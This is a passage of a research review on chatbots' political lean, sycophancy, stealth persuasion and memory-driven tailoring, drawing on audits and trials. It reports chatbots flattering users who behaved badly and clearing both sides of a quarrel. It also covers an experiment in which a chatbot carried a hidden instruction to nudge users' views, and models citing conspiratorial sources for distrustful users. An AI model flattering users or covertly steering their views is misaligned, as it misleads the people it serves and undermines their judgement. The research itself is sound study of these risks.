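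Some of this may reflect the wording of the requests more than any political view. No model wrote against the proposal in half or more of its texts on any of the 107 issues, although the proposals included both higher and lower taxes. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, two proposals that point in opposite political directions. One of the "neutral" requests was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the case in favour.

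An average can also combine very different texts. Grok wrote 12 texts in favor of a third legal gender, 25 balanced ones and 37 against, and refused three times. Its score was −0.46, which looks like mild opposition. Users could therefore read different views on the issue depending on whether they ask for a speech or a summary.

The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The measure may also make parties with mild views look closer to the models. Each party's position on an issue was −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored 0 on every issue would be 1 point from a party that always answered mildly and 2 points from one that always answered strongly,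 whatever their politics.

Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet finished checking the automatic grades against human ones. They also reached the models through a developer service and sent each request with no earlier conversation. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the team next wants to study what happens when a chatbot has the user's history, and whether its answers affect how people vote.

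### One-sided answers in 30 words

A Washington Post test in June 2026 produced a much harsher verdict. As Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains, the newspaper asked each model more than two dozen political questions and told it to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, gives the percentages:

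| Model | Left-leaning position only | Right-leaning position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. Grok's one-sided answers went in both directions and partly cancelled out across the test, while Gemini usually gave both sides in a single answer. Someone who asked one of these questions would have had a 73% chance of reading only one side from Grok, compared with 7% from Gemini. If one-sided facts make people more certain, as Rathje and colleagues concluded, balance within each answer matters more than balance across the test.

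Even Grok, which Musk promotes as "anti-woke", leaned left more often than right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok's developers trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output. That would fit Matthews's account of convergence.

OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room to give context. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, shows how much the 30-word limit and the other conditions mattered. Its author removed them one after another and recorded how often two models gave only the left-leaning side:

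| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions were those on which few Republicans supported the supposedly right-wing answer, or few Democrats supported the left-wing one. One asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a chatbot's saying no is little evidence of left-wing bias. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquest. This counted as balance, but presenting both sides of such a question could make people less certain of a moral view they have good reason to be sure of.

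An answer can mention both sides and still make one sound better. When other AI models graded the replication's remaining answers more strictly, they rated 67% of GPT-5.5's as at least somewhat left of centre, though only about one in ten as solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's as even-handed.

Part of the lean may come from the deference to experts that Williams describes. On climate change, vaccines and tariffs, reporting the expert consensus can put a chatbot on the side that Americans now associate with Democrats. The LessWrong author also suggests that models have an international outlook. Single-payer healthcare, for instance, is a left-wing cause in the United States but has wide conservative support in many other English-speaking countries.

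### Why the audits disagree

Forcing a chatbot to choose can make a slight lean look like a strong one. If a model leans slightly left on each of 20 issues, say by 55 to 45, it may choose the left-wing answer all 20 times. The same model might cover both sides fairly if it wrote an essay on each issue. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument, so it can also exaggerate the lean, though less than a forced choice does.

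Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at the University of Copenhagen used forced choices to get positions from the models behind several popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on statements from Danish election questionnaires. All the models were at the centre or to the left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats, according to the university's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

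That is close to what Bruinsma and colleagues found in Sweden, yet one university announced that chatbots were biased, and the other announced that most stayed in the middle ground. The two teams judged the chatbots by different standards. A model near a large centre-left party is moderate compared with the full range of parties in parliament, but it isn't neutral between left and right. The country also matters, because a position that is ordinary in Sweden may count as left-wing in the United States.

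Brandl's team also asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never made the Conservatives or the centre-right party Venstre their first choice. The three parties range from the far left to the free-market right, so a general lean to the left can't explain the pattern. Part of the reason may be that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources and may have little information about Danish parties.

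Another method is to ask readers whether chatbots' answers are slanted. The Post took its questions from a study that did this with 10,000 Americans. Schaul reports that participants preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, accepts that relying on users' perceptions has weaknesses, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. People may also overlook slant in their own favour, as participants did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

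None of these audits scored the sources that chatbots cite. A chatbot could summarise both sides of a debate fairly but link mostly to newspapers that favour one side. A user who followed the links would then read more one-sided coverage than the answer gave.

### Moderate about policy, flattering about conduct

The same kinds of chatbot that write moderately about taxes also told Reddit users who had behaved badly that they were in the right. One explanation is that chatbots tend to go along with what the user tells them. A question about taxes often doesn't reveal the user's opinion, and the model has learned from many published arguments on both sides. When a user describes a quarrel, that user's account is usually the only one the chatbot has. The user also has an interest in the answer and leaves out much of what the other person would say.

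The Swedish audit offers some support for this. The models tended to support whatever proposal the request contained. When told which side to take, they complied in 83% to 93% of the texts meant to favour a proposal and 97% to 99% of those meant to oppose one. This suggests that users can easily override a model's moderate default, although following an instruction to argue for something isn't flattery.

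A chatbot can shift its answer towards a user's view and still be more moderate than the user, which may explain why Burn-Murdoch's chatbots moderated hardliners even when they knew the hardliners' politics. If a chatbot's usual answer is −2 on a scale centred on 0, and it answers +3 to someone at +8, it has flattered that person by moving five points towards them, but its answer is still more moderate than theirs. In a private quarrel, a chatbot has much less to keep it from siding with the user, because nobody has published the other person's side.

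Matthews suspects that serious sycophancy affects only a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a lot of context. That may be true of delusions, but it can't explain why chatbots flatter users about their conduct, which Cheng and colleagues found in replies to single messages. A more serious explanation is that companies train their models to be especially careful about politics. Journalists and presidents complain about how chatbots handle party politics, but few people complain when a chatbot takes their side against a flatmate.

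An experiment could separate these explanations by giving ordinary chatbots policy questions and personal quarrels, with the user asking as an outsider in one version and saying which side they are on in the other. If the explanation is what users reveal, chatbots should become much more one-sided on policy once the user states a view, and much less flattering about a quarrel that the user describes as someone else's. If the explanation is special training on politics, the policy answers should stay balanced in both versions. Researchers could also have both people in a quarrel describe it separately, and count how often a chatbot tells both of them that they were right.

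## Do the effects found in experiments appear in ordinary use?

Chatbots seem to change political views much less in ordinary use than in experiments. In one large field trial, eight weeks of using a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views changed those views about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did. The effects of flattery may not shrink in the same way, since people who want support tell the chatbot what they think, so it can agree with them. There is little evidence on whether everyday use makes people more or less certain of their views.

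### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could also do something subtler, such as telling its chatbot to favour one side of an issue whenever it comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work.

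The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

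In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when a topic such as jobs or taxes offered a natural opening. The other groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups also each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

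The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to many everyday subjects, both of which should have made persuasion easier. Yet the stealth chatbot moved people's views towards its side by only 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and this was barely statistically significant. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The estimate for the stealth chatbot was 1 point, which could easily be chance.

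Some participants also noticed something wrong with the chatbot. The stealth group rated the service as more biased than people with the unmodified chatbot did (by 0.12 SD) and more inclined to persuade them (0.13 SD), and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD for each). Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying this would risk losing customers. But the stealth group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments may have kept some people from leaving.

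### Why the effect was so small

Velez and colleagues explain the result with an older idea from public opinion research, that a message changes people's views only if they receive it and then accept it. Everyone in a survey experiment receives the message, but in the stealth group the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. About 60% of the group saw at least one mention, and 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

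Even these figures would have been lower if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home page.

To estimate the effect on the people the chatbot reached, the researchers divided the average effect by the difference the instruction made to exposure. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points:

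effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The exact figure in the study is 0.068. The calculation assumes that the instruction could affect people's views only through those conversations.

Rarity can explain only part of the gap. If everyone reached had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Rarity can therefore explain the fall from 0.36 to 0.18, but the further fall to 0.034, a factor of about five, needs another explanation.

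One likely reason is that the arguments were brief. The sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make people more persuaded. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded.

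Timing may matter too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the stealth group had last seen a mention days or weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to mention the issue in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. This is only a hint, because these people weren't randomly selected. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it when they saw how small the stealth effect was, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If it had faded like the changes in candidate preference that Lin and colleagues measured, about 0.12 SD would have remained after a few weeks.

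An earlier test on the same service suggests that a chatbot's hidden bias changes people's views more when they have come to discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. They secretly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD. By the final survey, nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant.

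A determined company could do more than this by letting the chatbot argue at greater length, steering it towards biased sources, or training the model to be persuasive, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found can make a large difference. Velez and colleagues point out that a more forceful chatbot would be easier for users and outside auditors to catch. They also expect weaker effects on issues people already feel strongly about.

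### Flattery needs no opening

The stealth chatbot could act only after someone mentioned jobs or taxes, but a sycophantic chatbot can agree with a user's view from the first message, such as a complaint that their sister is being selfish about their late mother's house. People may also accept agreement more easily than opposition. So we can't assume that the effects of flattery also shrink to a tenth outside the laboratory.

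The trial doesn't provide much evidence about certainty either. The chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, so the small shift was mostly towards the middle of the scale, which would make people very slightly less extreme. But the questions about basic income measured people's positions, not how sure they were. Someone could have ignored every argument and become more certain as a result.

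All three groups also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using one compares with not using one. Ibrahim and colleagues included people without a chatbot in their three-week trial, but participants rated their certainty after each conversation, so researchers can use those ratings only to compare one chatbot with another. To measure the effect of ordinary use, researchers would need to give some people an unmodified chatbot for months, keep others from using one, and ask both groups how sure they are of particular moral views.

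Experiments on flattery may exaggerate its effect in everyday life because researchers choose the subject and usually instruct the chatbot to agree every time. In ordinary use, the effect depends on how often people bring up a moral or political view and how often the chatbot agrees with it.

### How often people raise politics

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which included academic research and help with government services. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes the 0.01% as the upper end of the margin of error.

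Political use rose sharply as the vote approached, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The table also includes Anthropic's figure for personal advice and a narrower measure from Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which counts conversations mainly about politics and public records.

| What the conversation was about | When (2026) | Share of conversations with Claude |
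|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues, broadly defined | September | 5.75% |
| Politics, broadly defined | Election Day | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | September | 0.51% |
| Elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | September | About 0.01% |
| Mainly politics and public records | April and May | About 0.5% |
| What the user should do in their personal life | March and April | About 6% |

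The personal advice figure is not limited to the United States, as far as Anthropic's description indicates, while the others are.

On the narrower measure, politics was about as common a topic as home furnishing. Free Systems also found that only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. State primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20%.

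Election use seems to have grown since 2024. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that it reached just over 1% of activity across Anthropic's products in the weeks before that year's presidential vote. The figures for the two years aren't directly comparable because the 2024 figure includes use through other companies' software.

People asked Claude for help deciding much more often in contests that get little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few voters have firm views about these contests, so chatbots may have more influence on them than on races at the top of the ballot. Velez and colleagues think people who raise politics with a chatbot are usually the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. But even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

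Some voters do ask chatbots about prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and asked Claude about strategic voting. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate, Nithya Raman. That advice could change her vote without changing her political views, because she had already decided that she wanted to stop Pratt.

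### How often people ask what they should do

For most of the year, more conversations are about personal advice than about elections. Among roughly 639,000 conversations, Anthropic found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to the University of Michigan, 27% of these were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money.

Anthropic's count includes people who may have no moral doubt, such as someone asking whether to change jobs, and leaves out people who asked for an opinion in general terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong. It therefore doesn't measure how many people ask moral questions. Still, many questions about relationships probably involve how to treat another person, and experiments found strong effects of flattery in those conversations.

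Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that an automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of Claude's advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This implies that sycophantic advice about relationships appears in about 0.18% of conversations (6% × 12% × 25%), or one in 550, which makes it about 18 times as common as asking Claude how to vote.

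Cheng and colleagues found a rate higher than 25% for Reddit quarrels, but they deliberately chose cases in which the poster seemed to be in the wrong. In ordinary conversations, many users have behaved reasonably, and agreeing with them isn't flattery. The classifier also has only the user's account, so it can't detect flattery that depends on facts the user left out.

### Letting a chatbot judge right and wrong

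In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they measured *value judgment distortion potential*, which means that a user delegates moral judgements to the chatbot, so that its values could override the user's own. A moderate case might be a user who regularly asks the chatbot whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user might write that they trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

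Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for such distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

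Sharma and colleagues also examined 7,883 conversations in which the potential for distorted value judgements was moderate or severe. The chatbot's most common contribution was to judge someone's character, for instance by calling a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Nearly all the users had asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong", and they rarely disagreed with the answer.

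Conversations involving moral verdicts about other people mostly did not escalate. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs about reality usually did, with users adding new claims each time the chatbot confirmed the last one. The spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated therefore seems to fit delusions about facts better than moral verdicts about other people.

The study measured the potential for distortion because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are. When the researchers looked for signs of actual harm, they found that about 0.05% of conversations showed users adopting distorted beliefs, and about 0.02% showed users taking actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and regretting it. They detected no distorted value judgements, but their method could find one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in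 the same conversation. It would miss, for example, someone who still believed a chatbot that had wrongly convinced them their partner was cruel.

The transcripts also don't show whether users became more certain. A person who asks "am I wrong" twenty times may end up reassured, or may keep asking because no answer reassures them. A verdict that a partner is abusive may also be correct.

The classifications are somewhat uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". The rough scale of the problem is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

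Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If developers train on such ratings, they may reward chatbots for giving confident verdicts as well as for agreeing. Among conversations that received user feedback, the share with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of people may have begun to leave feedback.

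### Chatbots compared with web search

The effect of everyday chatbot use depends partly on what it replaces, since someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about an election may search the web instead. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this in Britain in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their vote. When asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

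About half of the chatbot users said the chatbot had influenced their perspective, and 63% of those said the influence was in a liberal direction. But the moral advice experiments by Krügel and colleagues showed that people are poor judges of how chatbots influence them, so randomised trials are better evidence than these self-reports.

Luettgau and colleagues ran trials with 2,858 people in all. In the first trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of these subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool.

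People's political views also became more progressive on the subjects they had researched, but again by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A left-wing lean unique to chatbots therefore can't explain the shift. Research did not detectably change people's trust in institutions, experts or the media, and the two tools did not differ on this either.

The researchers also report no difference in "extremism", but they counted only how often people crossed the midpoint of the scale. That count would include someone who moved from slightly against to slightly in favour, but not someone who moved from mild to total agreement. The result therefore doesn't show whether chatbots affect how extreme people's views are. The trials also didn't measure how certain people were of their political views.

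In another trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support participants' existing beliefs or to persuade them of a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction made any difference compared with the ordinary version. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain. The results may differ because a chatbot has less to flatter when people are looking up whether a claim is true than when they are defending their opinion on gun control.

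The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that the trials covered only one country and a few models in short sessions. Many search engines also now put an AI summary above their results, so the difference between using a chatbot and using a search engine is less clear than it was.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans look up crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google, or with no help. The ChatGPT users learned more than people who had no help and felt confident in what they had learned, but not substantially more confident than the Google users. This was confidence in facts they had just read. A person could be equally sure of the crime rate after using either tool, yet the chatbot could still make them more certain that criminals deserve harsher punishment.

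## Do people end up with chatbots that share their views, as feared of social media?

ChatGPT's memory tilts its election answers slightly towards a user's party, but nobody has yet shown that this makes people surer of their politics. Social media research also gives some reason to expect modest effects, because people saw mostly like-minded material there, yet removing about a third of it hardly changed their attitudes. But a chatbot works differently from a feed, and in personal quarrels it may come closer to the filter bubble that people feared.

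### Choosing and tailoring

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that the internet would let people surround themselves with news and opinions they already agreed with. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk to each other, so Sunstein expected these "echo chambers" to divide citizens. The activist Eli Pariser described another cause in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He noticed that Facebook had dropped his conservative friends' posts from his feed, without his asking, because he clicked more often on links from liberal friends. A *filter bubble* is a supply of information tailored so that a person mostly sees what they already believe.

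Sunstein describes people choosing sources they agree with, while Pariser describes software choosing such sources for them. If the software is the cause, changing it should help, but people who want agreement may look for it elsewhere. Both can happen with chatbots. A person can pick a chatbot with a known slant or word a question to invite a particular answer. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can also adjust its answers without the user asking it to.

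### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed the content that all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of this content from friends, pages and groups on their own side of politics, and 14.7% from the other side. But only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

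The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users for three months around the presidential election. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed for some of them, which cut the share of such posts to 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group. This had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's ideology was, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. None of the eight outcomes measured how sure people were of their views.

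People's own choices explain part of this. Users with the altered feed were more likely than the control group to click on, comment on or share the like-minded posts they saw. Posts from sources on neither side also replaced most of the missing ones, so people didn't hear much more from their opponents. The experiment can't show what years of earlier Facebook use had already done, or whether adding like-minded posts would increase polarisation more than removing them reduces it.

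Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking and found no significant effect on affective polarisation, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. That paper's own experiment, on Twitter, measured people's feelings after each post. Posts picked by the engagement-based ranking left people feeling worse about their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. Both results could be right, since a post can annoy someone without changing how they feel a month later. Ranking might also encourage people to write divisive posts. An experiment that changes only a few people's feeds would miss this effect, because everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking.

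Other changes to people's feeds did affect hostility. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy offered randomly chosen Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. Those who saw more news from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions didn't change. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had subscribed, so the tailoring that Pariser described was real.

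In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, changing the tone of the feeds rather than their political balance. Participants saw either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. Hostility in the feed therefore seems to matter more than agreement. A chatbot that agrees with its user without insulting the other side might do little to increase hostility, even if it made the user more certain of their view.

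A feed can also push everyone in the same direction, which is a different problem from a bubble. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues switched some X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks. Those users moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but affective polarisation didn't change significantly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit with simulated users, suggests why. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for users of every leaning and showed right-leaning users fewer left-leaning posts. Conservatives on X may therefore get something like a filter bubble, while liberals see more posts they disagree with.

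YouTube's recommendations have a similar reputation for trapping people in their existing views. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage, in which more slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's attitudes. The experiments tested only short-term exposure.

### What changes when the source is a chatbot

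A social media feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes a new answer to whatever the user asks. Someone who asks "why is rent control a bad idea?" has already done much of the filtering that a feed would do. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people searched more selectively when they used language models to research politics, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*.

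Early chatbots also agreed with most of what people told them. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on 333 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, adapted from tweets. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, and the one that agreed most did so six times as often as it disagreed. These models are now very old, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

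In a newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) took 1,591 personal conflicts described on Reddit and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini two versions of each, one told from each side. With no special instructions, the model cleared both narrators of blame in 25% of cases. When its system prompt told it to put agreement first, it did so in 63%. Two flatmates who each ask a chatbot about the same argument may therefore both come away with its support, whereas on Facebook someone who had heard the other side might have commented.

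The lack of an audience could also help, because users have less reason to attack the other party in a private chat, where nobody applauds them for it. Memory is harder to see as a benefit, because it lets a chatbot tailor its answer to opinions the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation.

Other features of chatbots make a political bubble less likely. Millions of people use the same few models, whose default answers on policy are mostly moderate. A user who wants the opposing case can get it just by asking. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots, as it was a small part of what they saw on Facebook.

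### What memory did to election answers

The best test of memory so far used people's own ChatGPT accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers with 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November midterms, participants installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT the researchers' questions about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent every question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

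Two other AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing which answers had drawn on memory. The researchers needed repeated answers because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. If two answers without memory differed by 0.8 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without by an average of 0.9, only the extra 0.1 points would be due to memory.

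The real effect was about that size, at 0.12 SD or roughly 0.1 points, and was largest for questions about the news. Answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points. If memory moved answers to Democrats and Republicans equally far in opposite directions, it would widen the gap between the two sets of answers by about 0.17 points, on a scale six points long.

Some answers changed far more than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. When a chatbot's default answer leans left, as in the Ohio case, tailoring it to a conservative user can make it more balanced.

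ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both times with memory on. The project found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited, so most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Users would be unlikely to notice any of this, because each normally sees only one version of the answer.

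These results are preliminary. They may also understate the effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and people who word their own questions might reveal more about their views. The audit also did not measure what users thought after reading ChatGPT's answers.

### One remembered sentence

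Real memories contain many details, so it is hard to tell which matter. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) isolated individual details by giving six OpenAI and Anthropic models a one- or two-sentence memory about a user just before a question about the midterms. The models searched for sources, and every search returned the same ten articles. Most came from a balanced mix of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one made a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar recorded which articles the models cited across 3,000 trials. The table compares each memory with no memory and scores political balance from −1 (only left-leaning publishers) to +1 (only right-leaning publishers).

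| What the model remembered | Effect on the sources it cited |
|---|---|
| The user likes a particular publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| The user is a Republican | Balance of the first three sources moved right by 0.125 |
| The user is a Democrat | Balance moved left by 0.035, which could be chance |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the integrity of the midterms | Balance moved right by 0.123, and the false or conspiratorial article appeared in 6 more answers per 100 |
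| The user is a professor, or an estate agent | No significant effect |
| The user keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

A change of 0.125 is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The shift may be smaller for Democrats because the models' choice of sources already leaned left, so there was less room to move further.

Much of the increase in conspiratorial sources came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited these articles in 24% of answers without memory and 54% when its memory included the user's distrust. OpenAI's three models never cited them. A model may cite an article in order to correct it, but a user who already suspects fraud could still follow the link.

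Hagar found clear changes in sources, while the Princeton audit found almost none, probably because Hagar's memories were blunt and came immediately before the question, whereas a real account mixes politics with recipes and spreadsheets. Being a professor or an estate agent made no significant difference, even though professors are among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and estate agents among the most Republican. The models seem to have responded much more to what the memory stated about the user's politics or reading habits than to what they could have guessed.

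A chatbot's memory of its user can also increase flattery. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then used each student's history to generate new replies to requests for personal advice. A memory profile of the user raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Two other models, including the newer GPT 5.1, showed no significant change. On political subjects, the models' explanations came closer to a student's own views only when the model could correctly infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least roughly correctly for 71% of the students.

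Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so part of the increase may come from the length of the conversation. Switching off memory would not prevent that part.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

The effect of tailored answers on people over time is much less clear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's received no information about them.

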